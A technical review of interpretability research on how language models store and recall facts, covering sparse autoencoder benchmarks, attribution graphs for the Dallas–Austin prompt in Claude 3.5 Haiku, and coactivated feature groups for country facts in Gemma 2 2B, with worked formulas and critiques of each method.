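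They left out the reconstruction error in this test, unlike in their others, because keeping it often lowered the score by about 0.02. The error presumably still contains some information that the city is Paris, which works against the swap. This is modest evidence that some of the relevant facts lie outside the features.

Later work allows a rough comparison of scores on the same model and layer:

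| Method, Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Overall score |
|---|---|
| SAE with fixed random decoder directions | 0.57–0.62 |
| Gemma Scope SAE, about 65,000 features | 0.706 |
| SAEs for rescaled activations, average of five training runs | 0.717 |
| BatchTopK SAE, trained normally | 0.72–0.74 |
| BatchTopK SAE, directions kept near random starting points | Up to 0.78 |
| Supervised directions with a mask | 0.87 |

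Karvonen and colleagues reported the supervised score, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reported the rescaled-activation score. If doing nothing scores 0.5, the Gemma Scope SAE's score is a little more than halfway from there to the supervised score. The separation appears to be better than in GPT-2 small, but the prompts, attributes and city pairs were different, so we can't attribute the improvement to better SAEs.

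The Gemma Scope score comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which examines how much the benchmark's scores vary for the same SAE. Over five runs the overall score barely changed, and a difference of 0.004 between two single runs would be reliable. The cause score varied much more and would need a difference of 0.075. The mask can apparently lower the cause score and raise the isolation score without changing the overall score, so small differences in cause alone aren't worth interpreting. The overall score was also one of the few measures that could distinguish similar SAEs.

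A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained the SAEs with random directions in the table for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. When the directions were only kept near random starting points, these SAEs matched or beat a normal SAE, so the researchers argue that a good score doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

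The argument is right, but that baseline is not fully random. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so these SAEs had plenty of room to learn. The SAEs with completely fixed directions scored at least 0.10 lower than normal ones, which suggests that learned directions help. But random directions still scored around 0.6, which shows how much a mask can achieve by combining features from a pool of about 74,000.

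Feature splitting and absorption may not be the main obstacle either. *C²R* (2026) reduces both with a new training method, but its SAEs scored about the same on this test as ordinary ones. Perhaps the mask can already include the pieces of a split feature, or the country and continent are mixed in some other way.

Supervised methods remain ahead. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared ways of locating concepts across several tasks and also found that DAS did best and that SAE features were no better than neurons. Geiger helped develop DAS and is an author of *RAVEL*, the GPT-2 small study and *MIB*, so it's useful that a different group found a similar gap in *SAEBench*.

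### Why a supervised direction can win

An SAE learns one set of features from general text, whereas DAS learns its directions from examples of the swaps it will later be scored on. The choice of examples can also determine which kind of mistake DAS avoids. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), for instance, tried to isolate a city's language by using five examples that tested the language for every one that tested another attribute. An SAE gets no such guidance until the mask selects from its finished features.

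The mask also can't copy only part of a feature. An SAE might have one feature for Paris and one for Tokyo, each active on every mention of its city and on nothing else. Copying both from the Tokyo prompt would switch "Paris" off and "Tokyo" on, so the country, continent and language would all change. The score would be 0.5 even though both features were accurate. DAS could do much better on the same activations by finding the part of the difference between Paris and Tokyo that affects only the country.

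A sparsity penalty may well favour this kind of SAE, because one active "Paris" feature incurs a smaller penalty than separate features for France, Europe and French. Such an SAE would be poor at explaining how the model stores a city's country, but it could be very good at finding passages about Paris. A low score shows that the features don't divide the information the way the test does, but they may still be meaningful and the model may still use them.

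DAS can also find a separation that is partly specific to its training examples. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 dimensions, so for almost any way of labelling 40 cities, some directions separate the labels perfectly. DAS has to meet the stricter requirement of making the model give the right answer, but Chaudhary and Geiger split the swaps at random, so the same cities could appear in both training and testing. On a harder version of the original benchmark, with new cities, multi-task DAS, which trains for isolation as well as cause, scored only 65.6% on cause and 82.7% on isolation for the country in Llama 2 7B.

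### A version for landmarks

A version of the test with landmarks as entities would need attributes such as city, architect, year of completion and type of building. Copying the city features from Big Ben into a prompt about the Eiffel Tower should make the model answer "London" when asked for the city, without changing its answer about when the tower was built.

The country would need separate treatment, because it might be unreasonable to require the model to put the tower in London but still in France. In *RAVEL*, even the best supervised method couldn't fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, and the others struggled with the same pairs. It would be worth measuring whether the country changes with the city, but that change shouldn't count as a failure of isolation.

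Cities with several landmarks would make the test more informative. Copying the city features from the Louvre into a prompt about the Eiffel Tower should change nothing, since both are in Paris. Copying them from either one into a prompt about the Colosseum should make the model place it in Paris. If only the Eiffel Tower's values worked, the features would probably represent that building rather than its city. For a fair test, each city's landmarks should all be in either the training set or the test set.

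In the other direction, from city to landmark, the usual cause score no longer works because there is no single right answer. If L(E′) is the set of landmarks in the source city, one could instead use

Cause = share of swaps after which the model names a member of L(E′)

A model could get a perfect score by naming the Eiffel Tower every time Paris was the source, so the score would establish a link to one famous landmark at most. More specific prompts, such as one for the city's best-known art museum or cathedral, could test for links to other landmarks.

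Landmarks that the model doesn't know can't count toward the main score, because the model has no correct answer to copy or preserve. Removing them limits the result to facts the model already recalls well, and probably to famous places. The unknown landmarks could still serve as controls. If copying features from one of them makes the model confidently name a particular city, the features may contain a guess based on the language or style of the name. If copying the Eiffel Tower's city features into a prompt about an unknown landmark makes the model place it in Paris, those features are enough to produce the answer without any stored fact about that landmark. Both tests should exclude names such as "Sydney Opera House", which contain the answer.

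Landmark names also tend to be longer than city names, and the usual test changes only the last token. "Eiffel Tower" and "Tokyo Tower" both end in "Tower", and some of the information about the city may still be at an earlier token. Before testing any features, a researcher should swap the whole vector at "Tower" and check that the answer changes from Paris to Tokyo. If it doesn't, there is no reason to expect that swapping only some of the features at that token will change it.

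## From Dallas to Austin: tracing a two-step fact in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Swapping features between two cities shows whether those features affect the model's answer, but not how the model gets from the city's name to the answer. A person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would probably think of Texas first and then Austin. If a language model does the same, features for Texas should become active even though the prompt never mentions the state, and changing them should change the answer.

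### Five features behind "Sacramento"

Templeton and colleagues looked for steps like this in Claude 3 Sonnet, using the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento, the capital of California, and the model knew it. They measured each feature's effect on

m = logit(Sacramento) − logit(Albany)

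Albany, the capital of New York, was the model's most likely alternative among capitals that are a single token.

Ablation measures this effect directly but takes a separate run of the model for every feature at every token. Attribution is a cheaper estimate. It uses the gradient *g*, which gives the rate at which m changes as each number in the middle-layer vector changes:

attributionᵢ = fᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · g)

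If a feature has a value of 5, and moving one unit along its direction raises m by 0.3, its attribution is 1.5. This estimate assumes that m would keep changing at the same rate as the feature's value fell to zero. Templeton and colleagues also ablated every active feature, and the effects had a correlation of 0.8 with the attributions.

The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Some of these would have been hard to find by activation alone. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, the California feature 97th, and the Los Angeles feature, which responds to the city's telephone area codes, 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten that attribution ranked highest.

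The five features might have been about Los Angeles in general, so the researchers also asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which is the Boston Celtics. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. We would expect this if the model used the state only when the question needed it.

Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With a different alternative to Sacramento, the method sometimes picked out features broadly related to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts, it found only features for words in the prompt or for the answer.

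The list of features also doesn't show which features influence which. All five come from one SAE at one layer, where they can't influence each other. The result is consistent with a chain from Bryant to the Lakers to California, but it is equally consistent with the early layers using Bryant's name to retrieve the team and the state separately.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

To draw arrows, researchers need features in different layers and a way to calculate how much one contributes to another. This is difficult with SAEs because the MLP blocks between layers are nonlinear, so their output isn't a sum of separate contributions from earlier features. A transcoder gets around this problem by imitating the MLP, using a sparse set of features to predict the block's output vector from its input vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this approach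 to connect features, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended it to features that write to several layers.

In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual-stream vector, E(ℓ) is the encoder, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the estimate of the MLP's output. D(k→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors that layer k's features use to write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets any input below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger inputs unchanged.

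Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" made of features and the original attention layers. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so that trivial predictions didn't inflate the figure. Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

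A replacement that disagrees so often with the original model isn't a good basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back as fixed values. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale vectors between layers. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. But the construction guarantees this even with a terrible transcoder, so the match isn't evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

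### How to draw the graph

An attribution graph describes this corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much each unit of it adds to the target's input. To get w, the researchers add up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector through the residual stream and the frozen attention, leaving out routes that pass through another feature. Since everything between the features is now linear, the weights of a target's incoming edges add up to its total input.

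Suppose a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 1.5. A "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. A "state" feature contributes 0.6 and an error node 0.4, for a total input of 3. "Dallas" supplies two thirds of that input, but removing it would leave 1, which is below the threshold, so the "Texas" feature would switch off entirely. An edge weight measures the source's share of the input on this prompt, and ablating the source can have a larger effect than that share suggests.

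Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove most of them. They convert each target's incoming edges to absolute shares that sum to 1 and multiply the shares along each path. If "Dallas" supplies two thirds of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies half of the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", the two-step path has a strength of 1/3. With N as the matrix of shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

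B = N + N² + N³ + …

They then keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They measure influence without regard to sign, so a feature that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it equally strongly.

Finally, researchers sort the remaining features by hand into groups that seem to play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their connections, but neither produced all the groups they wanted.

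### The Dallas graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" promote a "say a capital" group, which makes the model more likely to write the name of a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promote the answer, Austin, directly and through a "say Austin" group.

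Some Dallas features also have positive edges straight to "Austin", without passing through Texas. This shortcut is unsurprising, since a model could easily learn that the two cities' names tend to occur together. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two-step recall and the shortcut at the same time.

To check the graph against Claude itself, they inhibited one group at a time and measured the others:

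| Group inhibited | Large fall | Little change |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas, "say Austin" | "Say a capital" |
| Capital | "Say a capital", "say Austin" | Texas |

Each intervention lowered "say Austin" but left the other branch intact. General damage to the model could explain the first effect but not the second. The answers also changed in line with what was inhibited. With the Dallas group inhibited, the model named other state capitals, as if it had kept the type of answer required but lost the state. With "say a capital" inhibited, it wrote something that wasn't a capital.

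The researchers then tried replacing Texas with California. They made a second graph for the same question about Oakland and noted which features represented California. When they inhibited the Texas group in the Dallas prompt and activated these California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

As in the swaps between cities, producing a specific new answer is stronger evidence than removing the old one. The prompt still said "Dallas", so the shortcut from Dallas to Austin was presumably still favoring Austin. But the swap doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes, because the researchers could strengthen the California features as much as necessary. Features for places other than American states sometimes had to be strengthened more. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the computation for this prompt.

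Naming the Eiffel Tower's city would take only one step, which makes it closer to another of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, in which their 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One set of features led from Jordan to basketball, and another from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing either set greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other set. A graph for the Eiffel Tower question might likewise have one branch for the building and another for the requested city.

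### How much the interventions confirm

Part of this agreement between graph and model is automatic. In these experiments, the researchers calculate how the changed features alter the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, hold the outputs at those values, and let only the later layers respond. They also keep the original attention patterns. If inhibiting Dallas lowers a Texas feature within the fixed range, that drop is guaranteed, because it comes from the same weights and attention patterns that the researchers used to compute the edge. The experiment does test whether the change carries on through the later layers to "say Austin" and the answer, so Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's output as the most important validation.

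Setting a group of features to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers used negative multiples of its original value. A feature can never be negative on ordinary text, so this not only removes Dallas but also pushes the model in the opposite direction. Ameisen and colleagues think this is necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the reported changes are a poor guide to typical ones.

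For a broader check, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. Some of this agreement is again automatic, because they held the MLP outputs fixed for the first few layers after each ablated feature. But the graphs are clearly informative about which features affect which.

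When the researchers disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and became less similar in later layers. This gives more reason to trust a single edge, or a short path such as Dallas to Texas to Austin, than a long chain of edges.

### A direction of influence

An attribution edge combines the decoder of one feature with the encoder of another, so it has a source and a target. In the Dallas graph, the Dallas features contribute to the Texas features, and the Texas features contribute to "Austin". Nearness and co-activation are symmetric, so neither could establish this order.

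The graph also gives some idea of how the model relates Texas to Austin. The Texas features alone would support many continuations, including other Texan cities, and the "capital" branch favours Austin. The relation "is the capital of" therefore appears as a second set of features acting on the same answer, rather than as a label on the Texas–Austin edge.

Nearness and co-activation remain useful for finding links that hold across many prompts. Leaving attention aside, two features in a cross-layer transcoder have a connection that doesn't depend on the prompt:

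V(s→t) = (sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers before *t*) · (encoder vector of *t*)

Many of the largest values of V are side effects of packing millions of features into the same space. In the 18-layer model, a significant share of even the largest positive values connected features that never activated together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied V by the average of a(s) · a(t), divided by the average of a(t). After this adjustment, more of the top connections made sense, although some pairs scored highly almost entirely because they often activated together.

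A cross-layer transcoder can also hide influence that runs both ways. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, then city and country features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the loop disappeared. If the loop exists in the model itself, a single arrow from Copenhagen to Denmark leaves out Denmark's influence on Copenhagen.

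### What the graphs leave out

Each graph covers only one prompt. We can't be certain from the Dallas graph how the model handles Houston, and we can infer even less about what it does when asked to name a city in Texas. The same feature can also matter for different reasons in different prompts. One feature in the Texas group is active on text about Texan law and government, which isn't obviously relevant to the state's capital.

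Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information reached the last word from "Dallas", but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Sometimes the missing explanation is the most interesting part. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model identified B as correct.

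*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examines this missing part for the Dallas prompt in one of Google's Gemma models. It finds that attention carries information about "state" to the word "containing", and that the model then matches "containing" with "Dallas". This adds a feature at "Dallas" labeled "predictable continuations", which is too vague a label to explain much about how the model gets to Texas.

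Error nodes cause a different problem. They feed into features but have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. In a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

Grouping by hand requires judgement, and someone who expects a Texas step may be quicker to see one. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing their groups before measuring the interventions. However, they chose which examples to publish, and they report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

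### Dallas in open models

Several groups have since traced the same question in models that anyone can download. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder, using 50 questions about state capitals. For the Texas question, it sorts the key neurons into six groups, including "Dallas", "state", "capital" and "say a capital". The two main groups for words in the prompt therefore reappear without sparse features. The labels are approximate, however. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and another to various places in Texas.

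*ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping for the same Llama model. Intervening on a group labeled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93.4%. The model seems to have kept the first step and lost the second, much as Claude stopped naming capitals when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited "say a capital". Changing many of the other groups one at a time left Austin's probability at about 96%.

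*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a larger test on 100 questions about capitals, half with an American state as the middle step and half with a country. An automatic procedure found a group of features for the right state or country in 97 of the graphs. People checked the other three and found suitable features in two. This partly answers the objection that Dallas was a lucky choice, but attribution graphs may not work as often on other prompts, because capital questions have an obvious middle step. Finding features for that step is also easier than showing that the answer depends on them.

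Two other studies tested that dependence without transcoder features. *MicroLens* (2026) applied "lenses", which translate a model's internal vectors into words, to Gemma 3 4B on 97 city questions. In 92% of the American examples, the state became readable before its capital, typically at layer 23 of 34, compared with layer 27 for the capital. This order fits two-step recall but doesn't rule out a shortcut. More importantly, replacing the state represented at the city's name with another state made the model give the new state's capital. The replacement worked only until around layer 25, by which point the model had also copied the state to the last word of the prompt.

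*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) ran a bigger experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,038 cities in 25 countries. It replaced the whole vector at the city's name with one from another prompt and counted how often the answer became the other country's capital:

| Layer of the replacement | At the city's name | At the last word of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4–12 | 82–84% | 0–5% |
| 16 | 72% | 0–5% |
| 20 | 58% | 0–5% |
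| 24 | 0% | 100% |

Swapping in the vector of another city in the same country left the answer unchanged 99% of the time, so the replacement itself did little damage. But replacing a whole vector doesn't show which route the model takes, because if Osaka's vector replaces Lyon's, the model will answer "Tokyo" whether it goes through Japan or straight from Osaka to Tokyo. Vectors from country names rule out the direct route because they contain no city. They changed the answer in 96% to 100% of cases at layers 4 to 16, so a representation of the country is enough for the second step.

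The main open tool for tracing with sparse features is circuit-tracer, a library that Hanna and colleagues released in 2025. They adapted the graphs to transcoders that each cover one layer, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. The library also works with cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a study of fact editing, uses the library with a 426,000-feature cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B.

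Computing power is no longer a great obstacle. *CodeCircuit* (2026) computed graphs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on a single graphics processor, keeping at most 8,192 feature nodes in each. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one high-end processor. The 426,000-feature transcoder is about one seventieth the size of the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it probably has separate features for fewer places.

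## Countries and capitals in Gemma 2 2B: groups of features that activate together

An attribution graph requires transcoders and someone to sort its features into groups. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided both requirements by using ordinary SAEs and automatically grouping features by how they activated together in a prompt. They then changed whole groups to see how the answer changed. One of their tasks covers the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries, which makes it one of the closest published experiments to the Paris question.

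### How the groups form

Each prompt gives three worked examples before the question. For capitals, the examples are Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and the last sentence is "The capital city of China is". Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and Deng and colleagues used an SAE with 16,384 features for each. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the prompt and record every feature's value on every token, except the special marker at the start of the text.
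2. In each layer, keep the features that are among the five most active on at least one token.
3. Draw an edge between two features in adjacent layers if their values across the prompt have a correlation above 0.9.
4. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, then remove any feature that has no edges.
5. Divide the remaining features into connected groups, in which a path of edges joins every feature to every other.
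6. Ablate each group and measure how much the model's predictions change.

The correlation in step 3 is the ordinary Pearson correlation. If *a* and *b* are the values of two features on each token, and ā and b̄ are their averages,

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²)

Here is an invented example with only five tokens:

| | The | capital | of | China | is | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
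| Feature A, layer 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature B, layer 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Feature C, layer 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

For A and B, the numerator is 70 and the two sums in the denominator are 48 and 104, so r = 70 / √(48 × 104) ≈ 0.99 and the procedure draws an edge. For A and C, r = −6 / √(48 × 26) ≈ −0.17, so it draws no edge.

Two features can easily pass the correlation threshold of 0.9 in one prompt. "China" appears only once, and if two features are active on that token and nowhere else, their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each one activates. A feature for China and a feature for words starting with "Ch" could therefore end up in the same group.

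The edges don't show the steps of a computation either. Most of the information in the residual stream at layer 4 is still there at layer 5, so two correlated features may be two SAEs' descriptions of the same information. A group is closer to one concept followed through the layers than to a chain of reasoning like the one from Dallas to Austin.

### Choosing a group for China

For step 6, Deng and colleagues measured the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

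KL = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

where p(w) is the probability of the next token *w* before ablation and q(w) its probability afterwards. The result is zero if nothing changes. Two or three groups per prompt usually had a much larger effect than the others. But the divergence is also large if an ablation merely damages the model, so it can't identify which group represents China.

The researchers first tried to identify the groups from their feature labels on Neuronpedia. Many labels fitted well, but none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, so a keyword search would have missed the Spain group. Some groups for the word "beautiful" had labels about Scotland, and some for translation languages had labels about programming.

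They therefore looked at the model's answers after each ablation and chose the groups that changed them most sensibly. For the capital of China, the results were:

| Group ablated | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| None | "Beijing" 97% |
| China | "Madrid" 39%, "Warsaw" 10%, "Rome" 9.5% |
| Capital | "the" 12%, "China" 6.7%, "Beijing" 6.4% |

The model still named capitals without the China group, but not the right one. Without the capital group, its output was still about China but no longer clearly named a capital. Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved similarly when researchers inhibited its Dallas and "say a capital" features.

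The same groups appeared for different questions. The main China groups from the capital and currency prompts were identical, and the language groups from China and Nigeria differed by only a few edges. Deng and colleagues defined each country's group as the features common to all three relations, and each relation's group as the features common to all ten countries. This probably excludes features specific to Beijing from the China group, because they would have to be prominent even when the question was about currency. If so, the model arrives at Beijing by combining two groups, and no single group represents the fact that Beijing is the capital of China.

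### Swapping countries and relations

To test the groups, Deng and colleagues asked the model direct questions without worked examples. They ablated the group for the country in the question, raised the features in another country's group, and checked whether the model answered for the second country. They did the same with relations, and with countries and relations together. They raised each feature by a fixed share of the highest value it had reached when they collected the activations, unlike in an interchange intervention.

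The other two tasks were translating 11 English words into Spanish, French or German, and transforming eight verbs, for example into the past tense. The table gives the percentage of swaps that succeeded. "Concept" means the country, word or verb.

| | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, whole groups | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Country facts, strongest single feature | 83 | 83 | 75 |
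| Country facts, Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 97 | 92 |
| Word translation | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Verb transformation | 48 | 23 | 19 |

When the researchers swapped the Nigeria group into a question about China's main language, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%, with "Yoruba" second and "Igbo" also in the top five. The Nigeria group therefore doesn't just promote one memorised answer. When they instead replaced the language group with the capital group, the model answered "Beijing", with a probability of 96%. Swapping in both the Nigeria and capital groups on a question about China's currency gave "Abuja" 70% and "Lagos" 25%.

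The scoring was fairly generous. An answer could be up to five tokens long and generally counted as correct if it contained the right name anywhere. In one swap from China's language to Nigeria's capital, the most likely first token was "Lagos", at 73%, but the full answer named both Lagos and Abuja. Some swaps required no change in the answer, because France, Germany and Spain all use the euro, and English is the accepted language for Nigeria, the UK and the USA. By my count of the answer lists, this affects 12 of the 270 country swaps.

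The strengths also flatter the results a little, because the researchers chose them for the highest success rate on the same swaps. The best strength for countries was 10% of a feature's highest recorded value:

| Strength for country groups | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful country swaps | 87% | 96% | 84% | 54% | 22% |

Choosing the strength on some countries and testing it on others would show how much of the 96% depends on this tuning. The paper's failure counts also don't match its success rates. It lists 24 failed country swaps out of 270 and 92 failed double swaps out of 540, which would give success rates of 91% and 83%. Most of these failures were near misses, in which the model typically gave the right kind of fact for the wrong country.

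In the main results, swaps to Poland and Spain succeeded 78% of the time, and swaps to the other eight countries always succeeded. Spain is also the only country whose labels never mentioned it, so the researchers may have chosen a poor group for it.

Deng and colleagues take the groups' advantage over single features as a sign that the model spreads a concept over many features. That's plausible, but a group also acts in many layers at once, so the advantage may only reflect a stronger intervention. A single feature with its strength tuned separately for the best result would be a better control than a group of equally active but unrelated features. The unrelated group wouldn't settle the question, because it would steer the model in the wrong direction.

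The method struggles with some of the verb tasks. Initially, swaps to the synonym, antonym and past-tense relations never worked, and most failed relation swaps produced unintelligible text. Tuning the strength for each relation raised the success rate to 87.5% for first letters and 50% for capitalisation, but only to 3.1% for the past tense. When the researchers swapped the past-tense group for the capitalisation group, the model sometimes wrote "The Past Tense Of The Word". The capitalisation group seems to control the style of the output rather than apply an operation to the verb.

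Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle relations such as antonyms, which have no fixed set of answers to promote. The relation "is in the city of" looks more like the country relations, since its answers are all cities.

### Layers and side effects

Eight of the ten country groups begin in the first layer. The China group continues through nearly all the layers, while the Nigeria group is mostly in the early and middle ones. The relation groups for country facts are in roughly the second half of the model, and their later features have larger effects than their earlier ones.

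This order fits the two-stage account of recall but is weak evidence for it. The country's name is in the prompt, so a first-layer feature may be responding only to the word "China", before the model has retrieved anything about the country.

To check for side effects, the researchers ablated the groups from one task and measured accuracy on all three tasks, which was 100% before ablation. When testing on the same task, they left out questions that overlapped with the ablated groups.

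| Groups ablated | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Ablating China's groups evidently doesn't stop the model from answering questions about other countries. Deng and colleagues left out the reconstruction error, and this omission can itself damage the model's performance. It seems to do little harm on these questions, since country facts stayed at 100% after they ablated the translation groups. But the test is too narrow to show whether ablating the China group affects what the model knows about Shanghai or Chinese history.

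Ten large, well-known countries are a small sample. The researchers also tried facts about Nobel laureates, but Gemma 2 2B wasn't accurate enough on them. They chose the groups by hand, using different rules for different tasks, and combined several groups for each word and verb. They propose an automatic rule that ranks groups by their effect and keeps the features common to all prompts for a concept, but they leave testing it to future work.

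They also tried the method with transcoders on word translation, where swapping the language succeeded only about 27% of the time. They had to lower the correlation threshold to 0.7 and skip the removal of common features. For some prompts, they could ablate nearly all the most active features without changing the answer, so the transcoders' reconstruction error probably contained much of the relevant information. Transcoder features describe what each MLP adds, which may be less likely to match from one layer to the next than the contents of the residual stream. Still, the groups included the language features that the developers of circuit-tracer had picked by hand.

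The groups may also be useful for comparing entities. In an experiment that they left out of their main results, the researchers built groups for 26 animals and measured how much the groups overlapped. Clustering the animals by this overlap recovered their taxonomic classes very accurately, with more mistakes for orders and families. A similar comparison could show whether the groups for the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower overlap more than those for the Louvre and the Colosseum.

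### Does the model combine the groups or just add them up?

The double swaps look like evidence that the model composes facts, applying "capital of" to whichever country is active. But a simpler process could give the same answers. Suppose the China group promotes everything associated with China, and the capital group promotes every capital. With invented logits:

| Possible answer | From the China group | From the capital group | Total |
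|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shanghai | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Yuan | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Madrid | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The model predicts Beijing because both the China group and the capital group promote it. Without the China group, Beijing is only one of many capitals the model could predict, and without the capital group, it is one of many words related to China. The ablations showed roughly this. The association between China and Beijing could then come entirely from how often the two words appear together in text.

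One could test this by measuring the logit of "Beijing" with both groups active, with only one active, and with neither:

interaction = m(both) − m(China only) − m(capital only) + m(neither)

In the table, this is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0, so the groups' effects add up. A clearly positive result would mean that the groups do something together that neither does alone. Deng and colleagues report success rates and probabilities for the swaps, but these don't provide this comparison.

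Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, build a similar interaction into the SAE itself. Their example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the company its own feature, or it can represent it with a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature. The second option looks the same as a passage that happens to involve both stars and coffee, because an ordinary decoder only adds directions. PolySAE also has terms for pairs and triples of features:

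x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + Σᵢⱼ fᵢ fⱼ dᵢⱼ + (terms for triples)

If "star" has a value of 2 and "coffee" a value of 3, their pair term adds 6 times its own direction, which could represent the company. If either feature is inactive, the term is zero. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE instead builds all the pair directions from a small set of shared patterns, which adds about 3% to the size of an SAE for GPT-2 small.

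Koromilas and colleagues then checked whether the pair terms merely reflected which features often occur together. In GPT-2 small, the strength of a pair's term had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active on the same token. The covariance of an ordinary SAE's activations, they report, had a correlation of 0.82 with this frequency.

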